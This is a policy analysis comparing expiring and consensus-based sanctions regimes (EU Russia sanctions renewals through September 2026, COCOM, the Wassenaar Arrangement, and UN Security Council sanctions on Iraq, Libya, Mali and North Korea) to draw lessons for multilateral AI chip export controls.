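Hungary, under prime minister Viktor Orbán, did most of the early bargaining. Machová (2026), in *EU se neshodla na prodloužení sankcí proti ruským občanům, proti bylo Slovensko*, recounts that it repeatedly used approaching expiry dates to win concessions, and that Slovakia often joined with its own demands. She also cites Politico's claim that the six-month cycle was a compromise to accommodate Orbán. That can at most explain why the cycle lasted, because the listings had run for six months at a time from the beginning.

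| Renewal | Demand | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025, economic | Hungary wanted guarantees on energy supplies after Ukraine stopped carrying Russian gas | A European Commission statement on protecting energy infrastructure |
| March 2025, listings | Hungary wanted several names removed | Four living people came off the list |
| September 2025, listings | Hungary and Slovakia wanted names removed | One person came off |
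| March 2026, listings | Slovakia wanted the billionaires Alisher Usmanov and Mikhail Fridman removed | Both stayed on; two other people came off |
| September 2026, listings | Slovakia and France wanted Usmanov removed, Slovakia and Luxembourg wanted Fridman removed | Both came off |

The January 2025 concession is the easiest to confirm, because the Commission published it. It was also small. The Commission offered to include Hungary and Slovakia in its talks with Ukraine, but the gas did not start flowing again.

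The EU's delistings in March 2025 included Usmanov's sister Gulbahor Ismailova and the Russian sports minister, Mikhail Degtyarev. UNN's *EU extends sanctions against Russia for another six months, one individual excluded* (2025) covers the single removal that September, which Slovak reports linked to a Slovak citizen, Jozef Hambálek. Agence Europe's *EU extends by six months its restrictive measures* (2026) records two removals in March 2026, along with those of five people who had died.

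The evidence linking a removal to a veto usually comes from unnamed diplomats. Alyona Vandysheva of Transparency International Russia told Meduza that the Council seldom gives its reasons. She thinks most such cases involve businesspeople for whom there is no evidence that the original grounds still apply. Fridman's case is hard to interpret because the EU's General Court annulled his first year of listing in April 2024. A government could therefore argue for his removal on legal grounds while also using its veto to get it.

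Some of the removals therefore count in favour of expiry. An expiry date forces officials to review the list, which is clearly necessary when it still includes people who have died.

There seems to be no confirmed case of the EU paying cash for a sanctions renewal. In December 2023 the Commission did give Hungary access to about €10 billion of EU funds that it had withheld over the independence of the courts, a day before a summit at which Orbán left the room so that the others could open membership talks with Ukraine. The Commission attributed the release to Hungary's judicial reforms, while critics in the European Parliament saw it as a payment. Either way, the vote was about membership rather than sanctions.

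The EU made its largest concessions when adding sanctions rather than renewing them. In June 2022 Hungary obtained an exemption for oil arriving by pipeline and kept Patriarch Kirill, head of the Russian Orthodox Church, off the list. In July 2025 Slovakia delayed the eighteenth package until the Commission gave it written assurances about the planned end to Russian gas imports. A state can hold out against new sanctions without much blame because the existing ones stay in place. Demands at renewal have probably stayed modest because a state that blocks renewal takes responsibility for ending all the existing sanctions at once.

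### Hungary changes government

In Orbán's last months in office, Hungary held up the EU's twentieth sanctions package over interrupted oil deliveries through the Druzhba pipeline. The EU adopted the package only after he lost the April 2026 parliamentary election to Péter Magyar.

The new government made a longer term possible. On 17 June, European Pravda's *ЄС може погодити продовження санкцій проти РФ одразу на рік* (2026) reported, citing a Radio Free Europe correspondent, that Hungary and Slovakia no longer objected to renewing the economic sanctions for twelve months. EU leaders agreed to the renewal the next day and adopted joint conclusions on Ukraine. Teraz.sk's *Lídri EÚ sa dohodli na predĺžení sankcií voči Rusku o 12 mesiacov* (2026) describes these as the first unanimous conclusions since March 2025, when Orbán refused to sign. On 25 June, the Council of the EU's *Council Decision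 (CFSP) 2026/1437* (2026) moved the end date to 31 July 2027.

Other governments soon began to hold out as Hungary had. Bulgaria was already objecting to the listing of Patriarch Kirill in the twenty-first package, and by September Slovakia, France, Luxembourg and Latvia had each held out over individual listings. Hungary also still had an interest in the listings. Anews' *EU agrees to lift sanctions on 2 major Russian oligarchs* (2026), citing press reports, includes it among the states that favoured Fridman's removal. In the earlier model, replacing one unreliable member raised the odds of renewal, but the 26 other states still had a veto and some of them used it.

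### The September 2026 deadline

The listings were due to expire on 15 September. The EU wanted to renew them for twelve months, as it had done with the economic sanctions. Only Slovakia objected when ambassadors met on 2 September, and it objected again on 9 September. *European Union fails to extend sanctions against Russia for one year* (2026), a report by the Ukrainian outlet Censor.NET, says Slovakia wanted to keep the six-month term and remove several people from the list.

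On 11 September France joined the demand to remove Usmanov. With one day left, the ambassadors extended the listings by seven days, to midnight on 22 September. The Irish government, which chaired the talks, told reporters that members needed more time to examine the proposals, according to European Pravda's *ЕС продлил санкции против Путина и Лаврова на 7 дней* (2026). The extension also needed unanimity, and Slovakia and France agreed to it, evidently preferring a longer negotiation to a lapse.

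The settlement of 22 September gave something to most sides. The Council renewed the listings for 36 months and dropped Usmanov, Fridman, a former university rector from Crimea and a company connected to Russia's "shadow fleet" of oil tankers. The Insider's *EU extends Russia sanctions for three years, lifts restrictions on billionaires* (2026) cites the EU's Official Journal for the names. The Irish presidency confirmed that the outcome was a compromise and defended the longer term, saying it "enhances the durability and predictability of the EU sanctions framework".

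Press reports describe what France and Luxembourg wanted. Euronews' *EU renews Russia sanctions but removes Usmanov at France's request* (2026) connects Usmanov's removal to a prisoner release by Azerbaijan. Meduza's *The EU lifted sanctions on Russian billionaires Alisher Usmanov and Mikhail Fridman* describes the exchange as a pardon for a French citizen in Azerbaijan. Luxembourg faced a $16 billion lawsuit from Fridman. The exchange is well reported, but its details are not officially confirmed, because a French official publicly cited only a "specific national security issue".

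France has been one of the stronger supporters of sanctions on Russia, yet it used the renewal deadline to pursue a matter in the Caucasus. This is a plain case of hold-up by a state that probably did not want the sanctions to end.

Latvia was the last to oppose the deal. It gave way through "constructive abstention", which lets a state decline to apply a decision while accepting that it binds the EU. Estonia had also seen no justification for the removals, and most other members agreed with the two Baltic states. They lost because the Council put the renewal and the removals into one decision. As Vandysheva pointed out, a single vote against it would have ended all the listings. Everyone knew that Latvia would not end the sanctions on 3,000 names to keep two on the list.

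If listings had stayed in force until every member state agreed to lift them, France and Slovakia would have needed Latvia's vote to remove anyone, and Latvia could have refused without giving anything up. Usmanov and Fridman would probably still be on the list. Anyone else whose listing was no longer justified might also have stayed on it until a court intervened.

The deal also made votes on the listings less frequent. On the old cycle, the EU would have faced five more between this settlement and September 2029. The objecting states gave up those chances to bargain in return for two names, which suggests that Slovakia's earlier insistence on six-month renewals was at least partly a bargaining position.

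The EU has kept adding names since. On 12 October the Council of the EU listed 77 people over the Russian parliamentary elections in occupied Ukraine, according to its *Ukraine’s territorial integrity* (2026). EEAS's *EU adopts its largest-ever package of sanctions listings* describes almost 1,600 further listings aimed at Russia's arms industry and its suppliers. But the three-year term has not become standard. That same month the EU renewed a smaller set of sanctions over Russian "hybrid" activities, such as disinformation, for only one year, according to The Brussels Times' *EU extends sanctions for Russia-linked hybrid threats to 2027* (2026).

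### Taking the central bank's assets out of the cycle

The EU had already removed one measure from unanimous renewal. After the 2022 invasion it immobilised about €210 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, most of it held at Euroclear, a securities depository in Brussels. The ban on moving the reserves was part of the economic sanctions, so a single member state could have freed them by voting against renewal. This risk became more urgent in late 2025, when the Commission proposed using the reserves to fund a loan to Ukraine. If the loan had been made and the sanctions had then lapsed, the EU would have owed Russia money that Ukraine had already spent.

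On 12 December 2025 the Council adopted a regulation that forbids returning the assets to Russia. The Council used Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets it take measures "appropriate to the economic situation" by qualified majority on a proposal from the Commission. Twenty-five states voted in favour, and Hungary and Slovakia voted against. Belgium, Bulgaria, Italy and Malta supported the regulation but recorded that their support did not mean they agreed to any use of the money.

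The regulation does not expire every six months. The ban ends when certain conditions are met, chiefly that Russia has stopped the war and compensated Ukraine and that returning the assets no longer threatens the EU's economy. A majority can therefore keep the freeze in place without the risk of a veto.

Orbán called the vote unlawful because it took away every member's treaty right to object. His legal argument is that sanctions belong to foreign policy, where the treaties require unanimity, and that the Council cannot avoid this by describing the same measure as economic. Defenders answer that the regulation addresses an economic danger to the EU, since a sudden return of €210 billion would strengthen Russia's war effort and impose heavy costs on European budgets and markets. They can cite the Council's use of Article 122 during the 2022 energy crisis, which the war had also caused. That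 precedent helps, but the energy measures regulated European markets, whereas this one withholds a foreign state's property for reasons that are hard to separate from foreign policy.

Critics also worry that the same approach could be used for other sanctions, because nearly every sanction has some economic effect. The Council's decision ten days later partly answers this concern. It renewed the rest of the economic sanctions by unanimity for the usual six months, and it did not try to protect the trade bans or the listings from a veto in the same way.

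The European Parliament separately objects that Article 122 gives it no vote. In 2025 it took the Council to court over a defence loan scheme based on the same article. The usual reply is that emergencies leave no time for ordinary legislation, but this is less convincing for a ban that may last for years. Russia's central bank considers the freeze an unlawful taking. The EU answers that the bank still owns the assets but cannot move them.

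The assets stayed frozen, but a few days after the vote EU leaders dropped the plan to lend against them. They agreed instead to borrow €90 billion for Ukraine on the markets, with Hungary, Slovakia and Czechia exempt from the costs.

### Proposals for majority voting on sanctions

Under Article 31 of the Treaty on European Union, leaders can end the veto more openly by deciding that the Council will take certain foreign-policy decisions by qualified majority. The Commission proposed this for sanctions in 2018. Nine governments, including those of France and Germany, formed a group in 2023 to promote majority voting in foreign policy, and Commission president Ursula von der Leyen called for it again in September 2025. The leaders would have to agree unanimously, so any state that wants to keep its veto can block the change.

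Majority voting would have settled the September 2026 dispute quickly. To block a decision, a minority needs at least four states with more than 35% of the EU's population. Even if Hungary had been willing to vote against the renewal with France, Slovakia and Luxembourg, the four could not have blocked it, because together they have under a fifth of the population.

Germany, France and Italy have close to half of the EU's population, and with any one other state they could still end the sanctions by refusing a renewal. A Latvian government that fears a deal between the large states and Moscow might reasonably prefer the present rule for new decisions, though the same rule worked against it in September. The best arrangement for Latvia would be sanctions that continue until all member states agree to end them.

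### Would supplier states behave the same way?

The EU has renewed its sanctions on Russia for more than a decade, including during a period when Hungary was openly hostile to them. This is good evidence that an expiring control can last that long when most members care about it and can compensate the few who care less. Both conditions are in doubt for AI hardware.

Russia is at war on the EU's border. A government that let the sanctions lapse would have had to explain its decision to Poland, Finland and the Baltic states, which see Russia as a direct threat and whose votes it needs on other issues. The chip controls address what China might do with computing power in the future, and China is also one of the chip industry's largest customers. The Netherlands and Japan may share much of the US concern about China, but they face nothing like an invasion next door. South Korea and Taiwan have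 security worries closer to home, though South Korea's centre on North Korea.

EU members also bargain with one another constantly. They share a budget, an energy policy and a calendar of summits, so the other members can nearly always find something a reluctant state wants. The supplier states have no common budget or standing forum for such trades. Washington has more to offer than any EU government, including tariff relief and promises of military support. But it would have to make each bargain separately, and a concession to Tokyo could lead The Hague to ask for the same.

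The size of the sanctions list also helped the EU keep renewing it. A lapse would have unfrozen the assets of more than 3,000 people and firms overnight, including Putin's, and few governments wanted to be responsible for that. If a Dutch licence requirement for one lithography machine ended, it would attract far less attention outside the industry, and a minister could present it as a technical adjustment.

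The economic sanctions include the measures most like chip controls, and the hard part there has been adding new ones. Each new package needed all 27 votes, with no deadline that punished delay, and Hungary and Slovakia won exemptions and caused the longest waits during these votes. Chip controls need frequent additions as the hardware changes. A group of suppliers that copied the EU's rules might renew its original list on time for years but fail to agree on controls for the next generation of chips.

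## What happens to a control list that only consensus can change?

Unlike the EU's sanctions on Russia, the control lists of COCOM and the Wassenaar Arrangement did not need regular renewal. A listed item stayed on the list until every member agreed to remove it.

### How COCOM listed goods and granted exceptions

COCOM kept separate lists for munitions, atomic energy and dual-use industrial goods. Casey explains that every addition or removal needed the agreement of all participants. Each government then enacted the agreed controls in its own law, because COCOM had no binding treaty or means of enforcement. It never published its lists, so researchers have had to reconstruct them by comparing national ones. Secrecy let European governments take part without a political fight at home, and deny their involvement if Moscow complained.

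Under COCOM, a government also needed a "general exception", approved by every other member, to export certain highly advanced goods to the Soviet bloc. Without consensus, the sale stayed blocked, just as an item stayed on the list. A "no-undercut" rule barred members from licensing a sale that another member had already refused to license.

The United States vetoed exceptions more than any other member, although it also applied for the most. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, it refused general exceptions for the Soviet Union as a matter of policy for most of the next decade. The other members resented this but could not overrule it.

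The US veto did much less to protect the list itself. American officials often wanted a total embargo on the Soviet bloc, and the United States cut its own exports to Eastern Europe from $350 million in 1947 to under $10 million in 1952. Western Europe depended more on that trade, and by the mid-1950s COCOM was removing goods from the list under European pressure. For most of its remaining years, COCOM controlled only goods with clear military uses.

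The United States could formally have blocked each of those removals, but European governments issued the licences and could have stopped enforcing an entry they no longer accepted. A US refusal would have kept the goods on the list without necessarily keeping them out of the Soviet Union. When Washington wanted stricter controls than COCOM would accept, it sometimes made a separate deal with the few states that mattered. From 1984 it coordinated stricter controls on supercomputers with Japan, and later with Canada.

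### Britain leaves the China list

The clearest test of the reverse veto came in 1957. During the Korean War the allies had banned the export of more goods to China than to the Soviet bloc, a gap known as the "China differential". After the war Britain wanted to end it, but the United States would not agree. British officials argued that the extra restrictions made little sense when China could get the same goods through the Soviet Union, and British firms wanted the Chinese market.

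On 30 May 1957, after talks among the allies had failed, Britain announced that it would apply the shorter Soviet list to China. Most of the other members followed within months. The United States kept its own near-total embargo on China until the early 1970s but could not make its allies keep their stricter controls.

Once Britain let its firms sell to China, every other government that kept the differential was giving up trade to a competitor for little strategic benefit. One exit made the next more likely, so the chance of losing several members at once is higher than suggested by the earlier odds, which treated the five supplier states as independent.

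Britain stayed in COCOM and went on applying the rest of the list, and the committee lasted another 37 years. A member that openly drops one restriction may do less damage than one that quietly stops enforcing many, because its allies know what it still controls.

### Two years without a common body

COCOM closed on 31 March 1994. Many US allies had come to see it as an obstacle to bringing Russia and the other former Soviet states into the world economy, and the US government was ambivalent about keeping it. Its successor did not begin work until 1996.

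In the meantime the former members agreed to keep using COCOM's lists as the basis for their national controls. They immediately lost their vetoes over one another's sales, but their exporters still needed licences for the same goods. The main US export control statute also lapsed in August 1994, and the president kept the regulations in force under emergency powers. Casey notes that presidents did this whenever these statutes expired.

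The list outlasted COCOM, the committee that wrote it, because each government had already put it into its own law and did not need a vote to keep it there. This is encouraging for the chip controls, which have never had a common body, but less so for licensing. COCOM's general exceptions and no-undercut rule had led members to apply the list in roughly the same way, and both ended with the committee.

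### How an item gets onto the Wassenaar list

The Wassenaar Arrangement has 42 participating states, while COCOM had at most 17. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Wassenaar Arrangement*, Wassenaar's governing body is the plenary, a meeting of all participating states normally held once a year, usually in December. Subsidiary bodies prepare recommendations for the plenary, and one of them, the Experts Group, works on the control lists.

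If no state objects to a proposal at the plenary, it goes into the next edition of the munitions list or the dual-use list. Dual-use entries have codes, such as 4.A.3.b for high-performance computers, and most set a technical threshold above which the control applies. National lists copy this system, so the same entry is 4A003 in American and European law.

Consensus gets harder as a group grows, even without a hostile member. If each government independently accepted a proposal 95% of the time, the proposal would meet no objection 42% of the time in a group of 17 and 12% in a group of 42. As in the earlier model, these figures describe objections, not the outcomes of final votes.

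As with any shared control list, a Wassenaar entry binds exporters only once their government writes it into national law. CSIS's *Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime* notes that members cannot make one another do so. Members can also apply the same entry differently. Wassenaar has no general exceptions, so a government may license the sale of a listed item as long as it notifies the others. Casey describes only a duty to consult a member that has refused the same export, in place of the no-undercut rule.

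This freedom affected chipmaking early on. CSIS recounts that when China launched Project 909, a programme to develop its own chips, in the 1990s, Japanese, Dutch and German companies sold it sensitive manufacturing equipment while US regulators were still discussing whether to approve American firms' applications. Under COCOM's rules, the United States could have vetoed sales of the most sensitive equipment.

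A willing government can still use the existing list to block exports. EUV lithography machines were on it well before the United States began pressing the Dutch to keep them from China. The Netherlands could therefore stop sales in 2019 by withholding a licence. The list did not cover the DUV machines that the Dutch government restricted in 2023, so the government had to write a new national regulation.

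### What the plenaries have agreed since February 2022

Russia remained a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement after it invaded Ukraine. In CSIS's *Wa, Wa, Wassenaar!*, William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at the US Commerce Department, pointed out that the arrangement has no mechanism for expelling a member and that several others would probably oppose an expulsion. He wrote that Russia's membership had made consensus on anything "virtually impossible". In 2023 SWP, a German foreign-policy institute, also described the arrangement as frozen.

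The published results show a narrower freeze. The table compares the last plenary before the invasion with the four that followed.

| Plenary | New controls | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | Ten new entries, seven of them in electronics | Threshold for computers raised from 29 to 70 |
| December 2022 | Supersonic flight technology and rim-driven submarine motors, among others | Updated entries on computers, lasers and inertial measurement equipment; three earlier controls confirmed |
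| November 2023 | Equipment for making certain electronic components, among others | Updated entries on high-performance electronics; clarified entries on sonar and encryption |
| December 2024 | Sub-orbital spacecraft; technology for making metal powders for 3D printing | Clarified entries on directed-energy weapons and chip substrates |
| December 2025 | None named | Updated entries on lasers and imaging sensors; removed some temperature sensors and underwater vision systems |

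The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2021) includes software for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors, which the most advanced factories were then starting to adopt. Russia accepted that control two months before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

Members kept adding controls afterwards. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022), which covers the first plenary held with Russia at war, records new controls on two technologies with obvious military uses. The Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2023 Outcomes* (2023) even includes a control on equipment for making electronic components, but does not identify the equipment.

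Wassenaar controls cover exports to every destination, which may explain why Russia accepted some of them. Russia may have its own reasons to keep submarine motors from third countries. But it has little reason to accept new limits on advanced chips when the states proposing them are already trying to cut off its supply.

The plenary publishes only what it adopts, so there is no public record of which proposals failed in which year or who objected. The best account of the failures is a 2026 analysis by Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. They report that Russia has been vetoing new entries and that Wassenaar has failed to adopt several major proposals since 2022. Members discussed controls on quantum computers, semiconductors and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing), which governments and the EU have since adopted on their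 own. Russia does not seem to have blocked everything even in these fields, since the plenary adopted a metal-powder control in 2024 (Wassenaar Arrangement, *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes*, 2024).

Russia is unlikely to be the only reason additions stall. SIPRI notes that negotiations over them can take a long time without a Russian veto. The US controls introduced since October 2022 target China, while Wassenaar's founding rules forbid targeting any state, and many members sell to China. Some of the chip proposals might well have failed even if Russia had not been a member.

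The United States, the leading member, has also lost interest. In March 2025 its Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), which summarizes that December's plenary, is the first such summary since Russia invaded Ukraine to name no new control. The summaries give examples and may leave out smaller additions, and one year is too little to tell whether a Russian veto or American absence was the cause.

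South Korea chairs the arrangement in 2026, and a plenary is planned for December in Vienna. Russia was still a participating state when the 2025 plenary closed, so a South Korean proposal on high-bandwidth memory, for example, would need Russia's consent.

The rule that lets Russia block additions also stops it from removing entries on its own. It cannot take EUV machines off the list alone, and neither can a member that wants to sell more of them. The 2025 plenary deleted two entries because all the members considered the items to have no military significance.

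### Entries with an end date

Wassenaar has made some exceptions to its default. The best known reportedly concerned encryption software, which scrambles data with a secret key that is harder to guess the longer it is. In December 1998 the members agreed to control mass-market encryption products with keys longer than 64 bits, but only for two years unless they unanimously renewed the limit. They dropped it in December 2000.

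The end date probably helped the members agree. Washington wanted tighter limits on strong encryption, while several other governments saw it as an ordinary commercial product. The governments that disliked the limit could accept it for two years, knowing that any one of them could then end it. This fits Koremenos's account of finite terms as insurance, but the same arrangement let the limit lapse against its supporters' wishes.

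Wassenaar Arrangement members were still using expiry dates in 2021, when they adopted entry 9.E.3.a.2.e for three years. The entry covers technology for pressure gain combustion, a way of getting more power from a gas turbine. A "validity note" in the *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) says that the entry is valid until 31 December 2024 and that "its renewal will require unanimous consent". The public statement from the December 2024 plenary does not mention the entry, so it is unclear from these documents whether members renewed it.

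Four other temporary entries seem to have survived. In 2021 the members revised an entry on equipment for making turbine blades and deleted its validity note, which made it an ordinary entry. The 2022 plenary then "confirmed the validity" of controls on sub-orbital craft, technology for lawful interception of communications, and digital investigation tools. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Regulations Revised to Add Emerging Technologies* traces controls on the same subjects to the December 2019 plenary. These appear to be the same controls, which would fit a three-year term. The December 2022 list has no validity notes for these three, so they too appear to have become ordinary entries.

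A hostile member does not necessarily use every veto it has. If those three controls were about to expire, Russia could have ended them in December 2022 by withholding its consent. It did not, even though it had invaded Ukraine less than ten months earlier. Perhaps it had no objection to controlling interception technology, or wanted something else from the meeting.

Wassenaar has in effect used expiry as a trial period. Members adopt a control on an unfamiliar technology for a few years, then add it to the permanent list if nobody objects at the end. Hesitant governments can agree to the control knowing that it may expire, and a well-accepted control doesn't face repeated votes. The weakness is that one state can still remove the control when the trial ends. Russia, for example, had changed greatly by the time a trial that began in 2021 ended in 2024.

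### Survival, application and technical currency

In 2020 Wassenaar cancelled its plenary and all its other meetings because of the pandemic. The Export Practitioner (2022) quotes the chair's statement that the lists adopted in December 2019 "will remain in force", and they did, without a vote. If the whole list had needed unanimous renewal in December 2020, 42 governments would have had to agree without meeting, or controls on thousands of products would have lapsed. The members have kept a common list in place for thirty years, through a war between two of them and the recent loss of American interest.

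Countries apply the list more unevenly, partly because not all of them belong to Wassenaar. Four of the five supplier states are members, but Taiwan is not, and neither are Singapore or Israel, which also have significant chip industries. Non-members often adopt the list, though they have no vote on it. The EU writes the list into a regulation that applies in all 27 member states, which gives it firmer legal force there than Wassenaar can.

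Members also take a long time to turn a plenary's decisions into law:

- The United States implemented some of the December 2021 decisions on 15 August 2022, including the one on chip-design software. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Regulations Updated to Reflect Multilateral Regime Changes* describes the rule that covered the rest, which followed in early 2023.
- The US rule for the December 2022 decisions came out on 18 October 2023, according to Visual Compliance's *Implementation of 2022 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023).
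- The EU published the 2023 decisions on 7 November 2024. The European Studies Unit's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2024* explains that the European Commission adopts such changes itself and that the European Parliament and the Council then have two months to object.
- The December 2024 list took effect in the EU on 15 November 2025, as Hogan Lovells' *EU updates Dual-Use Control List* and the EU's *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) show.

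These delays range from about eight to fifteen months. During that time an exporter in one member state may need a licence for a product that a competitor in another can ship freely. The EU uses delegated updates, in which officials change the technical values without a new political agreement, but the process still takes most of a year. The Commission's 2025 update also added items that the regimes had not agreed, one of several ways allies have worked around the freeze.

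A member whose controls go further than the shared list bears the cost alone. In 1999 the United States imposed stricter controls on satellites than other countries did. SWP reports that the US share of the satellite market fell from 73% to 25% in a decade, and that the US government concluded the controls had weakened its space industry without protecting the technology. Other countries' satellite makers would probably have gained some market share anyway, but few governments would want to risk a similar loss.

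The main problem with requiring consensus is that the list falls behind the technology. A technology that appears just after one December plenary has to wait a year for the next before it can be added. Even if nobody objects, national laws then take another eight to fifteen months to catch up, so exporters may be able to ship it without a licence for 20 to 27 months. Nvidia now releases new data-centre chips roughly every year, so a control adopted this slowly could arrive two generations late.

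In 2021 the members raised the threshold for computers from 29 to 70 weighted teraflops, a measure of how many trillion calculations a computer can do each second. This freed ordinary machines from licensing, a kind of change that a consensus body can usually agree on. But the measure counts calculations at 64-bit precision, while AI chips do most of their work at much lower precision. To cover AI chips properly, the members would have to agree on a different measure, and any one of the 42 could block it.

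This matters less for technology that changes slowly. A control on submarine motors or explosives can stay useful for decades without any change, so a rule that makes removal nearly impossible does little harm there. Chip controls cover both slow-changing and fast-changing items. The entry for EUV machines has needed little adjustment since 2019 because only one company makes them, whereas the limits on AI chips have needed repeated revision since 2022. Consensus could probably have protected the EUV control, but it would have left the chip limits out of date within a year or two.

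## What do UN sanctions show when both designs meet the same veto?

The UN Security Council has adopted both expiring and persisting sanctions under one voting rule, so the effect of the default is easier to see there than in the EU or Wassenaar. Every decision to impose, renew or lift sanctions needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. The Council's record therefore shows how a default interacts with a veto, but it provides little evidence of how often an ally would use one. The permanent members are rivals, and one of them sometimes sides with the target, whereas the supplier states are allies and much less likely to want a chip control to fail.

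### Iraq: sanctions that two members could prolong

On 6 August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the Council banned nearly all trade with Iraq. Thirteen members voted in favour, and Cuba and Yemen abstained. The resolution had no end date.

After the Gulf War, Resolution 687 of April 1991 said that the ban on Iraqi exports, chiefly oil, would end once the Council agreed that Iraq had given up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its long-range missiles. The Council also had to review the ban on sales to Iraq every 60 days. The sales ban had no expiry date, so it continued whenever members disagreed.

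The United States wanted more from Iraq than disarmament. President George H. W. Bush said in May 1991 that he did not want to lift the sanctions while Saddam Hussein was in power. In 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that the sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. By then France, Russia and China wanted to ease the sanctions, but the United States and Britain could each veto that.

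In 1993, the American legal scholar David Caron analysed this power, the reverse veto, as a problem of legitimacy. Many of the governments that have to carry out the Council's sanctions already suspected that a few states dominated it.

He proposed that the Council write a different voting rule for ending a measure into the resolution that creates it. For example, the resolution could let any nine members end the measure, even if permanent members objected. The measure would still continue by default, but no single state could prolong it. All five permanent members would have to accept such a clause in advance, and the Council has not made it a regular practice.

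Global Policy Forum, an advocacy group, argued in 2002 that the United States and Britain bore special responsibility for the suffering in Iraq because they used their vetoes to prolong the sanctions. It also assigned heavy responsibility to the Iraqi government. Later surveys cast doubt on the highest estimates of child deaths, but two UN humanitarian coordinators had resigned in protest during the sanctions.

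The Council could agree on exceptions more easily than on ending the sanctions. From 1996 it let Iraq sell oil in phases of about six months to buy food and medicine. In December 1999 it offered to suspend the civilian sanctions if Iraq cooperated with new weapons inspectors. Each suspension would have lasted 120 days unless the Council renewed it, so the United States could have restored the sanctions by vetoing a renewal. Iraq refused the offer.

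The previous inspectors had left in December 1998, and none returned for almost four years. In that time nobody could verify that Iraq had disarmed, which was the condition for ending the export ban. Losing the inspectors made the sanctions harder to lift as well as to enforce. Uppsala University's *Terminated sanctions* dates the end of the sanctions to Resolution 1483 of 2003, which the Council adopted two months after the US-led invasion.

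### Governments that stop complying

A reverse veto keeps a measure legally in force, but the Council depends on national governments to apply it. In 1992 the Council voted ten to none, with five abstentions, to ban flights to and from Libya until it surrendered suspects in the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. By 1998 many African governments considered the ban unjust, and in June the Organization of African Unity announced that its members would stop observing it from September unless the United States and Britain agreed to a trial in a neutral country.

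The two governments accepted a trial in the Netherlands that August. The Council then decided that the sanctions would be suspended automatically once the UN secretary-general reported that the suspects had arrived, which happened in April 1999. Like Britain when it abandoned the China differential in 1957, the African states could not end the restriction by vote, but they could stop applying it. The United States and Britain may have had other reasons to compromise, since they had wanted a trial from the start.

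### The turn to time limits

After ten years of sanctions on Iraq, France and other members that had failed to ease them pressed for end dates in new resolutions. Four sanctions regimes adopted within ten months had end dates.

| Resolution | Target | First term | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1298, May 2000 | Arms for Ethiopia and Eritrea | 12 months | Lapsed in May 2001 |
| 1306, July 2000 | Uncertified diamonds from Sierra Leone | 18 months | Renewed twice, lapsed in June 2003 |
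| 1333, December 2000 | The Taliban in Afghanistan | 12 months | Replaced in January 2002 by sanctions with no end date |
| 1343, March 2001 | Liberia | 14 months for arms, 12 for diamonds and travel | Renewed, then replaced in December 2003 |

The arms embargo on Ethiopia and Eritrea ended as its designers would have hoped. According to Arms Control Association's *UN Lifts Arms Embargo on Ethiopia, Eritrea*, the Council noted the two countries' peace settlement, let the embargo expire and warned that it would act again if fighting resumed. Ending the embargo required no vote, so no permanent member could block its removal to get something else.

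The Council still imposed some sanctions without end dates after the change that Lutz Oette called "The End of Unlimited Sanctions" in the title of his article in the European Journal of International Law. It dropped the end date for the Taliban and al-Qaida after the attacks of September 2001, and it set none for the sanctions on North Korea and Iran that it first adopted in 2006. Members seem to have accepted end dates mainly for civil wars and regional conflicts, where they expected the situation to change within a few years.

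An end date also does not specify what the target must do. Boon argues in *Terminating Security Council Sanctions* that clear criteria for both imposing and lifting sanctions make them more effective. The Council can set criteria for lifting sanctions without an end date, as it did for Iraq, but a permanent member can then refuse to accept that the target has met them.

### Two Russian vetoes, two defaults

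Russia has used its veto against both designs within seven months, and the votes were identical.

In August 2023 the Council voted on renewing its sanctions on Mali, which consisted of travel bans and asset freezes on a few people accused of obstructing a peace agreement. Mali's military government, a Russian ally, wanted them lifted. Thirteen members voted to renew them, China abstained and Russia vetoed the renewal. The sanctions expired the next day, and the mandate of the expert panel monitoring them ended a month later.

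On 28 March 2024 the Council voted on whether to renew the panel of experts for North Korea. Again thirteen members voted in favour, Russia vetoed and China abstained. This time the sanctions stayed in force, as the Associated Press (2024) reported, because they had no end date and only the panel needed renewal. To end the sanctions, Russia would have needed nine votes and no veto from the United States, Britain or France.

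The North Korean sanctions were also much larger and more important to the other members, who would probably have tried harder to save them. But they could not have overridden Russia if it was determined to veto. If the sanctions had expired each spring unless renewed, Russia could have ended them by itself that day.

### What North Korea's sanctions lost

The Council created the panel in 2009. By 2024 it had eight experts appointed by the secretary-general, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*. They investigated violations, such as arms sales and oil transfers between ships at sea, and reported to the committee of Council members that oversees the sanctions. The Council had renewed the panel for 14 years without a dissenting vote.

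According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee*, South Korea's ambassador told the Council that Russia had proposed a one-year sunset clause for the entire sanctions regime as a condition of renewing the panel. This was an unusually ambitious hold-up, because Russia wanted to use the panel's expiring mandate to make the sanctions expire too. If the others had agreed, any permanent member could have ended all the sanctions a year later by vetoing their renewal.

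They offered smaller concessions instead. Malta's representative said the draft linked the renewal to broader discussions on sanctions and made the panel's midterm report confidential. NK News reported that talks continued through April, but the panel disbanded at the end of the month after members failed to agree on any extension, including one on Moscow's terms. The other members let the panel end in order to keep the sanctions. That was probably the better choice, because they could set up another monitor without Russia but could not have passed the sanctions again.

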